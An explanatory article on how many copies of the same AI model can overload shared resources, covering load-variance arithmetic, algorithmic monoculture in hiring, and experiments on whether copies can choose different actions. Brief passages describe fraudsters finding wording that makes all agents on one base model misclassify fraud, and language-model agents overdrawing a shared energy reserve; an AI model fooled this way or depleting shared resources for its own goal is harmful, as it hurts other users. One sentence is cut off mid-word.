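# Shared infrastructure strain from identical behaviour across many deployed AI agents

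## How many copies can overload one resource

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions for a user, such as booking an appointment, filing a form, buying shares or sending a job to a server. Models differ mostly in their weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds to a given input. Companies run many instances, or copies, of a model at the same time, all with the same weights. Two people using products from different firms may well have agents that run on the same model.

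A shared resource is anything many agents use that can serve only so much demand at once. Its capacity is the most it can serve in a given period, and its load is the total demand on it in that period. It is overloaded when load exceeds capacity. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) lists charging slots for electric vehicles, radio bandwidth for drones and road intersections as resources that could be overloaded. Markets, websites and courts also fit the definition, though a court's capacity comes from the working hours of judges and clerks. Agents running on copies of a few models could all make the same choice at the same moment and overload a shared resource, even when each choice looks sensible by itself.

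*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses a simple model in which N agents share a resource with capacity C. In each round, every agent either requests one unit or stays away, without communicating with the others. More than C requests overload the system, and the damage grows with the excess. On a power grid, for example, a large excess can set off cascading failures that a small one would not. Fewer than C requests waste capacity. The model comes from the El Farol Bar problem, economist W. Brian Arthur's 1994 puzzle about people who each decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full.

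Overload and waste can happen together when there is more than one place to go. In an experiment by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, nine language-model agents each had one job left and one last chance to submit it to either of two simulated servers. The larger server could process six jobs and the smaller one two. If m agents choose the larger and b the smaller, the number of jobs completed is

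min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

If seven of the nine agents send their requests to the larger server and two use the smaller one, eight jobs finish on time, which is the most possible. If all nine use the larger server, six jobs finish on time and three agents miss their deadline while the smaller server is idle.

### One decision, applied many times

An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does, given what it has seen. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function from the agent's history to a probability distribution over its possible actions. The history includes what the agent has observed, the messages it has received and the actions it has already taken. For an agent built on a language model, the weights determine most of this function, and the history is the text the model is given, such as the operator's standing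 instructions, the user's request and the web page the agent has just opened. Two products built on the same model can therefore behave quite differently, but when their histories match, they have the same probability of taking each action.

Anthropic has written this idea into the document that guides the training of its Claude models, which it treats as the final authority on their behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different intentions send Claude the same message. It recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending a message and looking for the response that works best across all of them. For example, most people who ask which household chemicals combine into a dangerous gas are curious or careful, so Claude should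 reply to the whole group with a plain warning about what not to mix. Some tasks could cause so much harm that Claude should decline even if only one user in a thousand, or in a million, is malicious.

That exercise is about misuse, but overload can happen without any bad intentions. Suppose the same thousand users each ask for the earliest appointment at a clinic that opens its bookings at eight o'clock. Each user's best action is to send the request at eight sharp, so the clinic receives a thousand requests in the same second. The best action for one user is not the best policy for a thousand, even though none of them wants anything unreasonable. Askell and colleagues come closer to this case when they explain that Claude should be slow to act on its own judgment because it operates at scale, so its errors can compound or recur across conversations and become harder to correct.

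### Time, place and weakness

Agents can concentrate in three ways, and each puts a different kind of strain on a resource.

Concentration in time means that agents act at once. If 86,400 agents each send a service one request a day, spread evenly, the service receives one request per second, which a very modest machine can handle. If they all send their requests in the first second after midnight, the service receives 86,400 requests in that second. A financial example is a crowded trade, a position held by so many investors that the price moves against them when they exit together.

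Concentration in place means that agents pick the same option out of several, as with the nine jobs at the larger server. The agents don't have to act at the same time to cause strain. For example, automated trucks that all hold the same line within a lane wear the road along that line, even if they pass an hour apart. A random delay would thin out the midnight peak but wouldn't reduce this wear.

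Concentration in weakness means that agents fail from the same cause, which can happen without any excess demand at first. A thousand agents could work at different hours on different websites and still all stop on the day a common type of form changes its layout. A single disease can spread through a genetically uniform corn crop in the same way. The extra load comes afterwards, often on a different resource, such as the telephone line that a thousand users now call. If the agents all retry when the fault clears, the shared weakness leads to concentration in time.

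The same arithmetic gives the possible variation in the number of agents that act in a given minute, pick a given option, or fail on a given day.

### The same policy without the same action

Identical copies can act differently, because a policy can assign probabilities to actions and each copy can draw a different action from the same probabilities. For example, a thousand agents can all follow the rule "flip a coin; on heads, use the larger server; on tails, use the smaller" and split roughly in half. This requires private randomness, meaning that each agent receives a random number the others do not. Mori and Johnson also describe a random policy common to all the agents as safe as long as the draws are independent. In their account, trouble starts when agents apply similar deterministic reasoning to the same recent history.

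Ezaki and colleagues calculated how many of the nine jobs the agents could complete if they all followed the same random rule. If every agent independently picks the larger server with a probability of about 0.74, the group completes 7.40 jobs on average, compared with eight under a central dispatcher and six when all nine agents pick the larger server. A well-chosen probability therefore recovers most of the loss without any communication, but not all of it, because the split still varies by chance.

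They then tested the distinction directly with language models. Each agent saw a number between 0 and 1, with no instruction about what to do with it. All nine agents in a group saw the same number in one condition, and each saw a different number in the other. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, agents picked the larger server about equally often in both conditions, in 160 of 216 decisions when the group saw the same number and 158 of 216 when its members saw different numbers. Yet groups that saw the same number completed 5.12 jobs on average, compared with 7.25 for groups that saw different numbers.

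The difference comes from how correlated the choices were within each group. Under a common number, 17 of the 24 groups sent every job to the larger server, while the other seven sent most of theirs to the smaller one, where only two jobs could succeed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed a similar gain from private numbers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 did not, because private numbers spread load only if the policy uses them, and it picked the larger server every time, whatever number it was given.

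In GPT-6.1 Sol, the two conditions differed in the correlation between agents' choices, which an observer could not have detected by recording only how often agents chose each server.

### How correlation changes the total load

Suppose each of N agents acts with probability p in a given period, and each agent that acts adds one unit of load. The mean total load is Np, whether or not the agents' actions are correlated.

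It does enter into the variance, the usual measure of spread. For a single agent the variance is p(1 − p). For a sum, one adds the variances of the N agents and then the covariance of every ordered pair of different agents, of which there are N(N − 1). If r is the correlation between any two agents' actions, each pair contributes rp(1 − p). Here r is 0 when the actions are independent and 1 when they always match. Altogether:

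Variance of total load = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

Mori and Johnson derive this formula in an appendix to explain why agents that reason alike are riskier than agents that flip coins. The square bracket shows the reason. The number of pairs grows almost as the square of the number of agents, so even a weak correlation between any two agents, added up over all pairs, soon outweighs the agents' separate variation.

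If 10,000 agents each use a service in a given minute with probability 0.1, the mean load is 1,000 requests. If the agents are independent, the variance is 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 900, so the standard deviation is 30. If every pair of agents has correlation r, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 9,999r. The standard deviation rises to about 301 at r = 0.01 and about 949 at r = 0.1.

If the owner of the service sets capacity at the mean plus three standard deviations, a common rule of thumb, independent agents require capacity for 1,090 requests per minute. At r = 0.01 the requirement is about 1,900, and at r = 0.1 it is about 3,850. The last figure is three and a half times the first for the same average demand, and most of that capacity will be idle most of the time.

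A correlation of 0.01 between two agents is negligible, and someone watching only that pair would need about 40,000 rounds of observation to distinguish it from zero with ordinary statistical confidence. But with 10,000 agents, a correlation of just 0.0001 between each pair is enough to double the variance of the total load. Testing agents one or two at a time will generally miss this effect, which is much easier to see in the swings of the total load.

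Size makes the contrast sharper. Large services normally benefit from pooling, since the ups and downs of many independent users partly cancel. The relative swing, meaning the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how far they do. With p = 0.1 it comes out as follows:

| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 42% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 30% | 95% |
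| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 30% | 95% |

For independent agents, the relative swing falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√N. With a fixed positive correlation r, it levels off at √(r(1 − p)/p), where p is each agent's chance of acting in a given minute, however many agents are added. Correlation can also be slightly negative. A rota that lets exactly 1,000 of the 10,000 agents act each minute holds the load at 1,000, while the load from independent agents would still vary.

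Copies that draw their actions separately can still be positively correlated, usually because of a shared signal, which is information that many agents receive in the same form at the same time. Suppose all 10,000 agents read a status page that makes each of them act with probability 0.07 in some minutes and 0.13 in others, equally often. The agents are independent within any one minute, but their actions rise and fall together across minutes, which gives a correlation of 0.01. In general, r equals the variance of the common probability divided by p(1 − p). A response of only three percentage points either way is therefore enough to produce the tenfold increase in the standard deviation.

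Variance measures the typical size of swings in load, not the size of the worst peaks, so the capacity figures above can be too high or too low. In the status-page example, the load stays near 700 or 1,300, so a capacity of 1,900 is more than the owner needs. In another case, the agents might act independently in 99 minutes out of 100, and in the remaining one either all act, with probability 0.1, or none do. The mean is still 1,000, the correlation 0.01 and the standard deviation about 301, but about once in a thousand minutes all 10,000 agents arrive together, far exceeding a capacity of 1,900. To choose a capacity, the owner therefore needs to know what causes the correlation as well as its size.

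Greater correlation between agents can make overload less frequent, even when capacity equals the mean load. Mori and Johnson argue that the added spread makes overload more likely in that case, and this holds in their small examples. If three independent agents share a resource that can serve one of them per round, and each requests it with probability one third, they overload it in 7 rounds out of 27, or 26% of the time. If all three always do the same thing, the figure is 33%. But with 10,000 agents and a mean load and capacity of 1,000 requests per minute, independent agents exceed capacity in just under half of all minutes, typically by a few dozen requests, while perfectly correlated agents exceed it by 9,000 requests in one minute out of ten.

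## Three views of what causes the strain

The owner of an overloaded service needs to know why the agents' actions coincide before choosing a remedy, because each explanation suggests a different one. The agents may be copies of one model, and so make the same choices and the same mistakes. Or many agents may be responding to the same news, prices and opening hours, in which case agents from rival developers would cause just as much strain. Or the agents may be following a badly chosen rule, which the model's owner could rewrite for every copy at once. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same overload.

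### Sameness as the hazard

Training a leading model costs so much that few organisations can do it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that many agents will therefore probably run on a few similar models, and will share security holes, biases and ways of failing. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) argues that if many trading institutions rely on very similar agents trained on overlapping data, the agents may respond alike to a common signal, and decisions that make sense for each institution could together destabilise the market. More varied agents might improve prices by bringing in different information.

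When many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, the condition is usually called algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, and most early warnings were about unexpected shocks, such as a disease in a uniform crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm without any shock, even when it is more accurate than the alternative.

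In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a ranking from the only vendor of a hiring algorithm. Both methods make random errors, but the algorithm makes fewer. The two firms' human evaluators err independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they receive the same ranking with the same errors. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

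Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator puts the best one first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan use a standard description of noisy rankings called the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2 for the human and 2.2 for the algorithm, which produce those percentages, a firm can expect to hire someone of the following value:

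| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it, and each ends up with 61.9 when it could have had 62.1.

The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the algorithm, the first hire is worth 73.9 on average, compared with 71.4 under human evaluation. But the firm that hires second has to take the next candidate on the same list, who is worth 50.0 on average. With human evaluators, the second firm judges the remaining candidates independently, and its hire is worth 52.7.

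Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem applies to any pool of candidates and pattern of errors that together meet two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be worth more on average than the next one. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better if the rival used the less accurate method. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though both would do better if they both used human evaluators.

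The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as a human. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers a human evaluator, because an independent opinion helps when the firm hires second. As the algorithm improves, it reaches an accuracy at which the firm no longer minds which method it uses. Write U(H) for the expected value of a human-ranked hire when the firm goes first, U(AH) for its value when the rival has already hired with the algorithm, and U(HH) for its value when the rival has already hired with a human. At the point of indifference:

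Total value if both use the algorithm = U(H) + U(AH)

Total value if both use humans = U(H) + U(HH)

The condition about rivals makes U(HH) larger than U(AH), so the total would be higher if both firms used humans. A slightly more accurate algorithm gives both firms a definite reason to adopt it, but if the improvement is small enough, the total is still lower than with humans.

The losses in their examples are modest. In one case with three candidates, the shared algorithm reduces the total value by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of a possible 0.552. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another common description of noisy rankings, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In some cases with 15 candidates, a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

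Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) left open how large the loss could become. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos settled the question for a more general version of the model in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). For any number of firms and algorithms, the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what self-interested firms achieve, provided that no candidate has a negative value and every ranking method is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. They find this reassuring, although half the value could still be lost.

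Both results concern the quality of selection, and nothing in either model can overload. The firms take turns, and each hires someone who is still available, whereas some agents at an overloaded server get nothing. The hiring theorem shows that a tool can be the best choice for every user and still leave all of them worse off, but it can't show that copies of a model will overload a shared resource.

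Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has applied the idea of monoculture to AI agents. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use "monoculture collapse" for what happens when agents built on the same or similar models fail together on the same input. In their example, a fraud detection system like a bank's has five agents with different jobs, such as monitoring transactions and scoring risk, all adapted from one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The fraud continues until human auditors notice the pattern.

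The agents in this example don't have to influence each other. Reid and colleagues treat such influence as a separate problem, conformity bias, in which agents repeat and reinforce an error that one of them has expressed. Monoculture collapse comes from how the system was built, so keeping the agents apart won't prevent it. Buying from several developers may not prevent it either, since their models often have similar designs, training data and training methods. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, a later explainer, cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, independent wrong guesses would match a third of the time. The largest and most accurate models made the most similar errors.

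Shared errors can also create load. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) stud
outcome homogenization, where the same people receive the same result from every organisation that uses a shared system. A job applicant rejected by a widely used screening tool has good reason to apply to many more employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, 2026) found that applicants would need to apply widely to ensure that a human considers them. Each extra application adds work for someone, so identical decisions can cause high volume.

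Real cases are still scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists correlated failures among the risks of multi-agent systems, but describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited.

### Volume and shared signals

If the agents in the clinic example came from ten different developers instead of being copies of one model, the clinic would still receive a thousand requests at exactly eight, because the agents have the same goal and follow the same clock.

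*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar point about interacting agents in finance. It argues that using different underlying models will not stop them from moving together, and recommends separating the environments in which they interact. It also cites an experiment on information cascades, in which traders ignore what they know and copy earlier traders. Language-model agents did so in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the finance professionals in the original experiment, even though people have no weights in common.

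Both influences can be put into one equation. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which uses simulated markets, divides the part of an agent's action that does not correct the market price into three components:

agent's deviation = family component + common component + individual noise

Agents from the same model family share the family component. All agents share the common component, whoever built them. If the variances of the three are a, p and e, the correlation between two agents from the same family is (a + p)/(a + p + e), while for agents from different families it is only p/(a + p + e). With a large number of agents split equally among F families, the average correlation is therefore about

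(a/F + p)/(a + p + e).

Adding families reduces only the first term. If the family and common components each make up 5% of the variance, the average correlation is 0.10 with one family and 0.055 with ten, and it never falls below 0.05 however many families there are. For a large population, the standard deviation of the total is proportional to the square root of the average correlation, so it falls by about a quarter with ten families and by less than 30% with any number. If the common component were close to zero, having many families would remove most of the swing. The claim that different agents would crowd "just as much" is therefore true only when the common component dominates.

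In the simulation, the largest source of the common component was the agents' identical starting holdings. Whatever model they used, the agents hit their cash or inventory limits at similar times and responded similarly. Another source was misleading market commentary, which every agent drew from the same pool and which led to the same errors in all model families.

Private goals may be enough to exhaust a resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents each had surplus electricity by day and needed more at night. Each agent's goal was to maintain its own supply, and none was instructed to preserve their shared reserve. The agents overdrew the reserve, which reduced later service for all of them. This fits a long-standing explanation of why people overuse common land and fisheries, in which each user gets the whole benefit of taking more and bears only part of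 the harm. However, every run used four copies of one model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixed group would have done better.

Volume also determines whether sameness matters at all. Ezaki and colleagues calculated how many jobs a group loses unnecessarily if every agent picks the larger of two servers. With n jobs, h rounds left before the deadline, and capacities of a and b jobs per round at the larger and smaller servers, the loss is

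min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha).

The predicted loss is two jobs in the original task, but zero with six jobs, or with nine jobs and a second round. Claude Haiku 5.5 matched these predictions exactly. It picked the larger server every time in all three settings, and this lost no jobs in the two where the server could handle the demand.

If overload comes mainly from volume and shared signals, the owner of the resource can deal with it without knowing which models the agents use. The clinic could add capacity, charge a small fee for the most popular times, or limit how many requests it accepts per minute and queue the rest. All three also work on human users. But a price can backfire because it is also a shared signal. If the clinic makes nine o'clock cheaper and every agent sees this at once, they may all move to nine o'clock.

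### A common rule as an advantage

Every user in the clinic example would be better off if the requests were spread out, but no single user gains by waiting. A developer whose model runs most of the agents does have a reason to spread them out, because its own users would benefit from the shorter queue. It could have each copy pick a random minute between 8:00 and 8:30. On this argument, the danger comes from a bad common rule, which is easier to fix because there is only one. The owner of a fleet of automated trucks could similarly program each truck to hold a slightly different line within the lane.

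Researchers who are otherwise wary of monoculture make parts of this case. Reid and colleagues mention easier maintenance and greater predictability as possible benefits of standardisation, and organisations give up these benefits when they make their agents different. Bommasani and colleagues note that sharing a system spreads the effort of building it over many users. Predictability matters for load in particular, because a service operator can plan more easily for 10,000 copies of a policy it has tested than for 10,000 unfamiliar policies.

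*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that a better rule for using an algorithm's scores can relieve crowding without changing the algorithm. In its model, all firms see the same score s for each applicant, which is the probability that the applicant passes an interview. Each firm can interview only a limited number of people, all firms choose at the same time, and an applicant with several offers accepts one at random. If n firms interview the same applicant and would all reach the same verdict, each can expect s/n hires from that interview.

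For example, suppose ten firms can each interview one person. If they all pick the top applicant, who scores 0.9, each can expect 0.09 hires, for a total of 0.9. A firm that instead interviewed an applicant scoring 0.5 whom nobody else had chosen could expect 0.5 hires. If the firms spread out over ten applicants who score about 0.9, they can expect about nine hires in total. Baek and colleagues prove that when interview capacity is very small, firms that take their competitors into account make almost N times as many hires as firms that all pursue the top scorers, where N is the number of firms. They also do nearly as well as a central planner could.

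The firms need to know how many others are interviewing each applicant, but Baek and colleagues show that a firm can't reliably work this out from its own hiring record. Even choosing the better of two pools of applicants could take hundreds of observations. They conclude that the hiring platform has to tell firms where the crowding is. An AI developer might have a similar advantage over its users, since it can observe requests from many copies while each user sees only one agent's results.

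A rule also has to tell every agent what to do, as Ezaki and colleagues found in their server task. They gave each agent a private random number, and their first rule sent agents with a number below 0.22 to the smaller server and let the others choose. This helped Claude Haiku 5.5, but with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, completed jobs fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the agents that could choose also went to the smaller server. A later version sent all the others to the larger server. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 followed it exactly and completed an average of 7.46 of a possible eight jobs, but GPT-6 Luna did no better than with the first version. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that a coordinating AI could instead assign jobs one by one while tracking the remaining capacity, but they did not test this.

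The argument for a common rule is weakest where no single owner controls enough of the load. Companies that build products on a model write their own instructions for it, and users add theirs. If a developer with a tenth of the clinic's users asked them to wait, most of the benefit would go to its rivals' customers, who could take the early appointments. Its users might then switch to an agent that sends requests at exactly eight. In such a market, the clinic may be the only party with both the information and the motive to spread the load.

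### Where the views part

If copies of one model still bunch together when given private random numbers and a clear rule for using them, their sameness is a hazard that a better rule can't remove. The owner can use this method to reduce the strain if it makes the copies spread out. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, found both bunching and spreading in the same models. In two of the models, about 90% of groups of four were unanimous when every agent saw the same identifier, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Private random numbers brought the groups close to independent choice.

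To separate the effect of the model from that of the signal, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed. If a group of different models crowds as much as a group of copies given the same message, the signal is responsible. If it crowds less, the model matters too. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), fifty copies of one GPT model used two roads almost equally under one traffic message, but crowded onto a single road when the message included an extra sentence of warning. The researchers attribute the crowding to similar models combined with shared information, but they did not test groups of different models. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), they also found that the effect depended on the combination of model and signal. Numerical summaries of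 the group's state aligned GPT agents and histograms did not, but Claude agents did the opposite in one of the settings.

Service records can show whether the strain comes from too many requests overall or from too many arriving at once. If load exceeds capacity even when averaged over a whole day, changing the timing of requests won't be enough. If the average is far below capacity and failures come in short bursts, the problem is timing, and a random delay of a few minutes should relieve it. A burst alone doesn't show that identical models are the cause, because any agents scheduled for the same time would produce one. The service's owner would also need to know whether agents on the same model send requests closer together than agents on different models.

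The most direct test of whether variety helps would be to replace half the copies with another developer's model while keeping the number of agents, their messages and the capacity the same. Smaller swings in load would support the view that identical models cause the strain, while unchanged swings would suggest that shared signals cause it. The result may depend on how much capacity is available. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, a combination of varied models and learning increased overload when capacity was scarce and reduced it when capacity was plentiful. Models from different developers may also behave more alike than expected. When Ezaki and colleagues showed the same identifiers to GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini models, the models made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen independently.

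The case for a common rule also depends on how quickly the owner can repair a common fault. Suppose 10,000 agents each do one task a day, at random times, and a fault in their shared model lasts six hours. About 2,500 tasks would fail, and the users affected might all call the same helpline. If the agents were split equally among ten models that failed on different days, each fault would affect only about 250 tasks. The owner of a single shared model would have to repair the fault in 36 minutes to keep failures that low. Records of how long owners take to get a working fix onto every copy after the first failure would show whether they can do this. Even a very fast repair would not help if all 10,000 agents acted in the first second of the fault.

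## Can copies of one model choose different actions?

A developer can spread out the load from its agents only if copies of one model can act differently from each other. Computer scientists answered part of this question long before language models existed, by studying machines that run identical programs.

### Identical machines

In 1980, Dana Angluin showed that identical machines in an anonymous network, where they have no names or numbers to tell them apart, cannot always elect exactly one leader if their program is deterministic. A deterministic program always produces the same result from the same starting point and inputs. No such program can elect a leader in an anonymous ring, for example, although a program that uses random numbers can, as *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) recounts.

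The simplest case has two machines, A and B, joined by a cable. They run the same program and start with the same contents in memory. In the first round, each machine works out a message from its program and memory, so A and B send the same message and receive the same message. Each then updates its memory using the same old contents and the same message, so their memories still match when the second round begins. The same argument applies to every later round, so if A ever declares itself leader, B does so at the same moment.

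Letting the machines communicate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each machine runs a program that claims the larger of two servers and switches to the other if both machines have claimed the same one. Both machines claim the larger server, then both switch to the smaller one, then both switch back. A more sophisticated program would also fail, because both machines would run it and still make the same choices.

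The proof depends on the machines being in matching positions. *Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the example of a line of machines that can tell left from right, so each can identify itself by its distance from the left-hand end. Timing also matters, because two real machines rarely run at exactly the same speed. The slightly faster one might claim a server first, but the program can't guarantee this.

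Two identical machines can choose a leader by tossing coins. Each tosses one and tells the other the result. If the results differ, the machine with heads becomes leader, and if they match, both toss again. The chance that they are still tied after k rounds is (1/2)^k, which is below one in a thousand after ten rounds but never reaches zero. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains why no random method is guaranteed to finish by a fixed deadline. If one were, a programmer could write a fixed list of coin results into it and get a deterministic program that elects a leader, which Angluin showed to be impossible. Alternatively, a programmer can give the machines different numbers, so that the one with the lower number always becomes leader.

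At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random, separately for each copy. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely option. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely option, so two copies with the same input should give the same reply unless small numerical differences between runs change the result. At ordinary temperatures, Angluin's proof doesn't apply and copies can act differently. Finding out how often they do requires experiments.

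### Naming a city that nobody else names

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 12 simple requests, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet, to 16 language models and 301 people in the United States. Each request came in three versions. The picking version required only a valid answer. The coordination version offered a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and the divergence version offered one for giving a different answer. Each model answered every version of each request 50 times, with no memory of its earlier answers.

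The researchers then calculated the agreement rate, the probability that two randomly chosen answers to the same request match:

| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies changed their answers to suit the task, and they were much better than people at finding a common answer. For example, the models chose the number 1 in 6% of answers when asked only to pick, and in 79% when asked to coordinate. When asked to diverge, copies gave the same answer less often, but still more than seven times as often as people did.

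The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly understood what the divergence task required. Their most common plan was to choose something obscure, which is sensible for one agent but does little to separate two copies that have the same idea of what is obscure.

The agreement rate for two copies is the sum of the squares of the probabilities of each answer. A model that names one favourite letter half the time, and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 25, will match its copy 26% of the time:

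0.5² + 25 × 0.02² = 0.26.

If the model chose evenly among all 26 letters, the figure would be 1/26, or about 4%. Two copies can therefore do almost as well as people at this task without knowing anything that tells them apart, provided they favour no letter.

Some models were much better at diverging than others. When trying to give different answers, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%, while copies of Google's small Gemma 3 model agreed 93% of the time, about as often as when they were trying to match. Models that reason step by step before answering generally did better. These figures come from models available in November 2025, and their wide range suggests that copies of a model don't inevitably agree at a high rate.

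Ballestero and colleagues also changed the temperature in ten of the models. The lowest setting raised agreement in all three versions. The highest setting lowered it, but by too little to rule out chance, and people were still better at diverging. Higher temperature also makes it harder for agents to match when a task requires it.

Changing the procedure helped more than simply asking the models to differ. The researchers asked each model to list 100 valid answers, or as many as exist, and then choose one from its list at random. Copies of the same model chose the same answer 12% of the time, and pairs of different models did so 4% of the time. So the models could produce plenty of answers and choose among them more evenly, though they still chose some answers on their lists more often than others.

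Copies agreed least often, only 4% of the time, when one drew from a list and the other did the ordinary divergence task. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect on average, but it helped models that don't reason step by step.

### Identifiers in place of dice

A model's built-in randomness can also disappear when its input contains something else it can use to decide. Ezaki and colleagues found this in their experiment with identifiers, the long codes that software attaches to users and records. Each agent in a group of four chose whether to participate in a round. The group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction that participated, so the group did best when about a third of its agents took part. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the group's size. Most prompts included an identifier.

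The first experiment tested agents one at a time to see how their choices depended on the code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly behaved as if they read the code as a number, divided it by the largest possible value, and participated if the result was below one third. The codes use the digits 0 to 9 followed by the letters a to f. Under this rule, an agent participates if its code starts with 3, which is about a fifth of the way up the range, and stays out if it starts with b, which is about 70% of the way up.

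Nothing in the prompt suggested this rule, and GPT-6 Sol didn't follow it when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning. Other models followed different rules. GPT-5.4 mini, for instance, tended to participate when the code was divisible by three. The researchers inferred these rules from the agents' choices and don't claim to know how the models computed them.

For a single agent the threshold rule works well, because a random code falls in the lowest third of the range a third of the time. The code serves as a die that someone has already rolled. What happens to a group depends on whether its members all see the same roll. With 64 groups in each condition, GPT-6 Sol gave these results:

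| What the agents saw | Agents participating | Unanimous groups | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | 24% | 39% | 0.067 |
| A different random number each | 33% | 20% | 0.051 |
| A different random identifier each | 36% | 13% | 0.041 |
| One shared identifier | 36% | 91% | 0.211 |
| Different identifiers with the same timestamp | 95% | 78% | 0.385 |

For comparison, agents that each participate independently with probability one third have an average loss of 0.056 and are unanimous 21% of the time. Agents with private random numbers came close to these figures because they participated exactly when their number was below one third. This held in all 768 decisions, across GPT-6 Sol, Gemini and GPT-6 Luna.

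The row without an identifier shows that identical prompts alone don't make copies act together. GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 39% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if copies chose independently at the same rate. Adding a shared code to the prompt removed most of the variation between copies.

Gemini never participated when it had no identifier. In an earlier test of the same task, its reasoning summaries often included the argument that identical agents with identical prompts would all choose the same thing. If they do, it is better for nobody to participate, because the loss is then 0.111, compared with 0.444 if everybody participates. This argument is close to Angluin's, and it would be correct for deterministic copies. But if each copy had independently participated with a probability of one third, the average loss would have been 0.056, half the loss when nobody participates.

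### Correlation and bias

A shared identifier and a common timestamp both led to groups acting as one, but for different reasons. Ezaki and colleagues separated the reasons by splitting the average loss into three parts:

average loss = squared bias + independent variation + covariance.

Bias is the gap between the average participation rate and the target. Independent variation is the variation that remains when agents choose separately, and covariance measures how much their choices vary together.

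When GPT-6 Sol agents shared an identifier, they participated about as often as they should have, but all at once. Squared bias was only 0.0005, while covariance made up 0.153 of the total loss of 0.211. Under a strict threshold rule, all four agents would participate for a third of the shared codes, giving a loss of 0.444, and none would participate for the other two thirds, giving a loss of 0.111. The average loss, 0.222, is four times the loss from independent choices and twice the loss if no agent ever participated.

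The timestamped codes produced bias. They used the common UUIDv7 format, which starts with the time of creation and ends with random digits. Read as a number, a code created in September 2026 is only about 1/157 of the way up the range, and such codes will stay below one third of the range for almost three thousand years. Nearly every agent therefore participated. Squared bias accounted for 0.375 of the 0.385 total loss, and the covariance was close to zero. Many groups were unanimous, but no more than expected from four independent agents that each participate 95% of the time.

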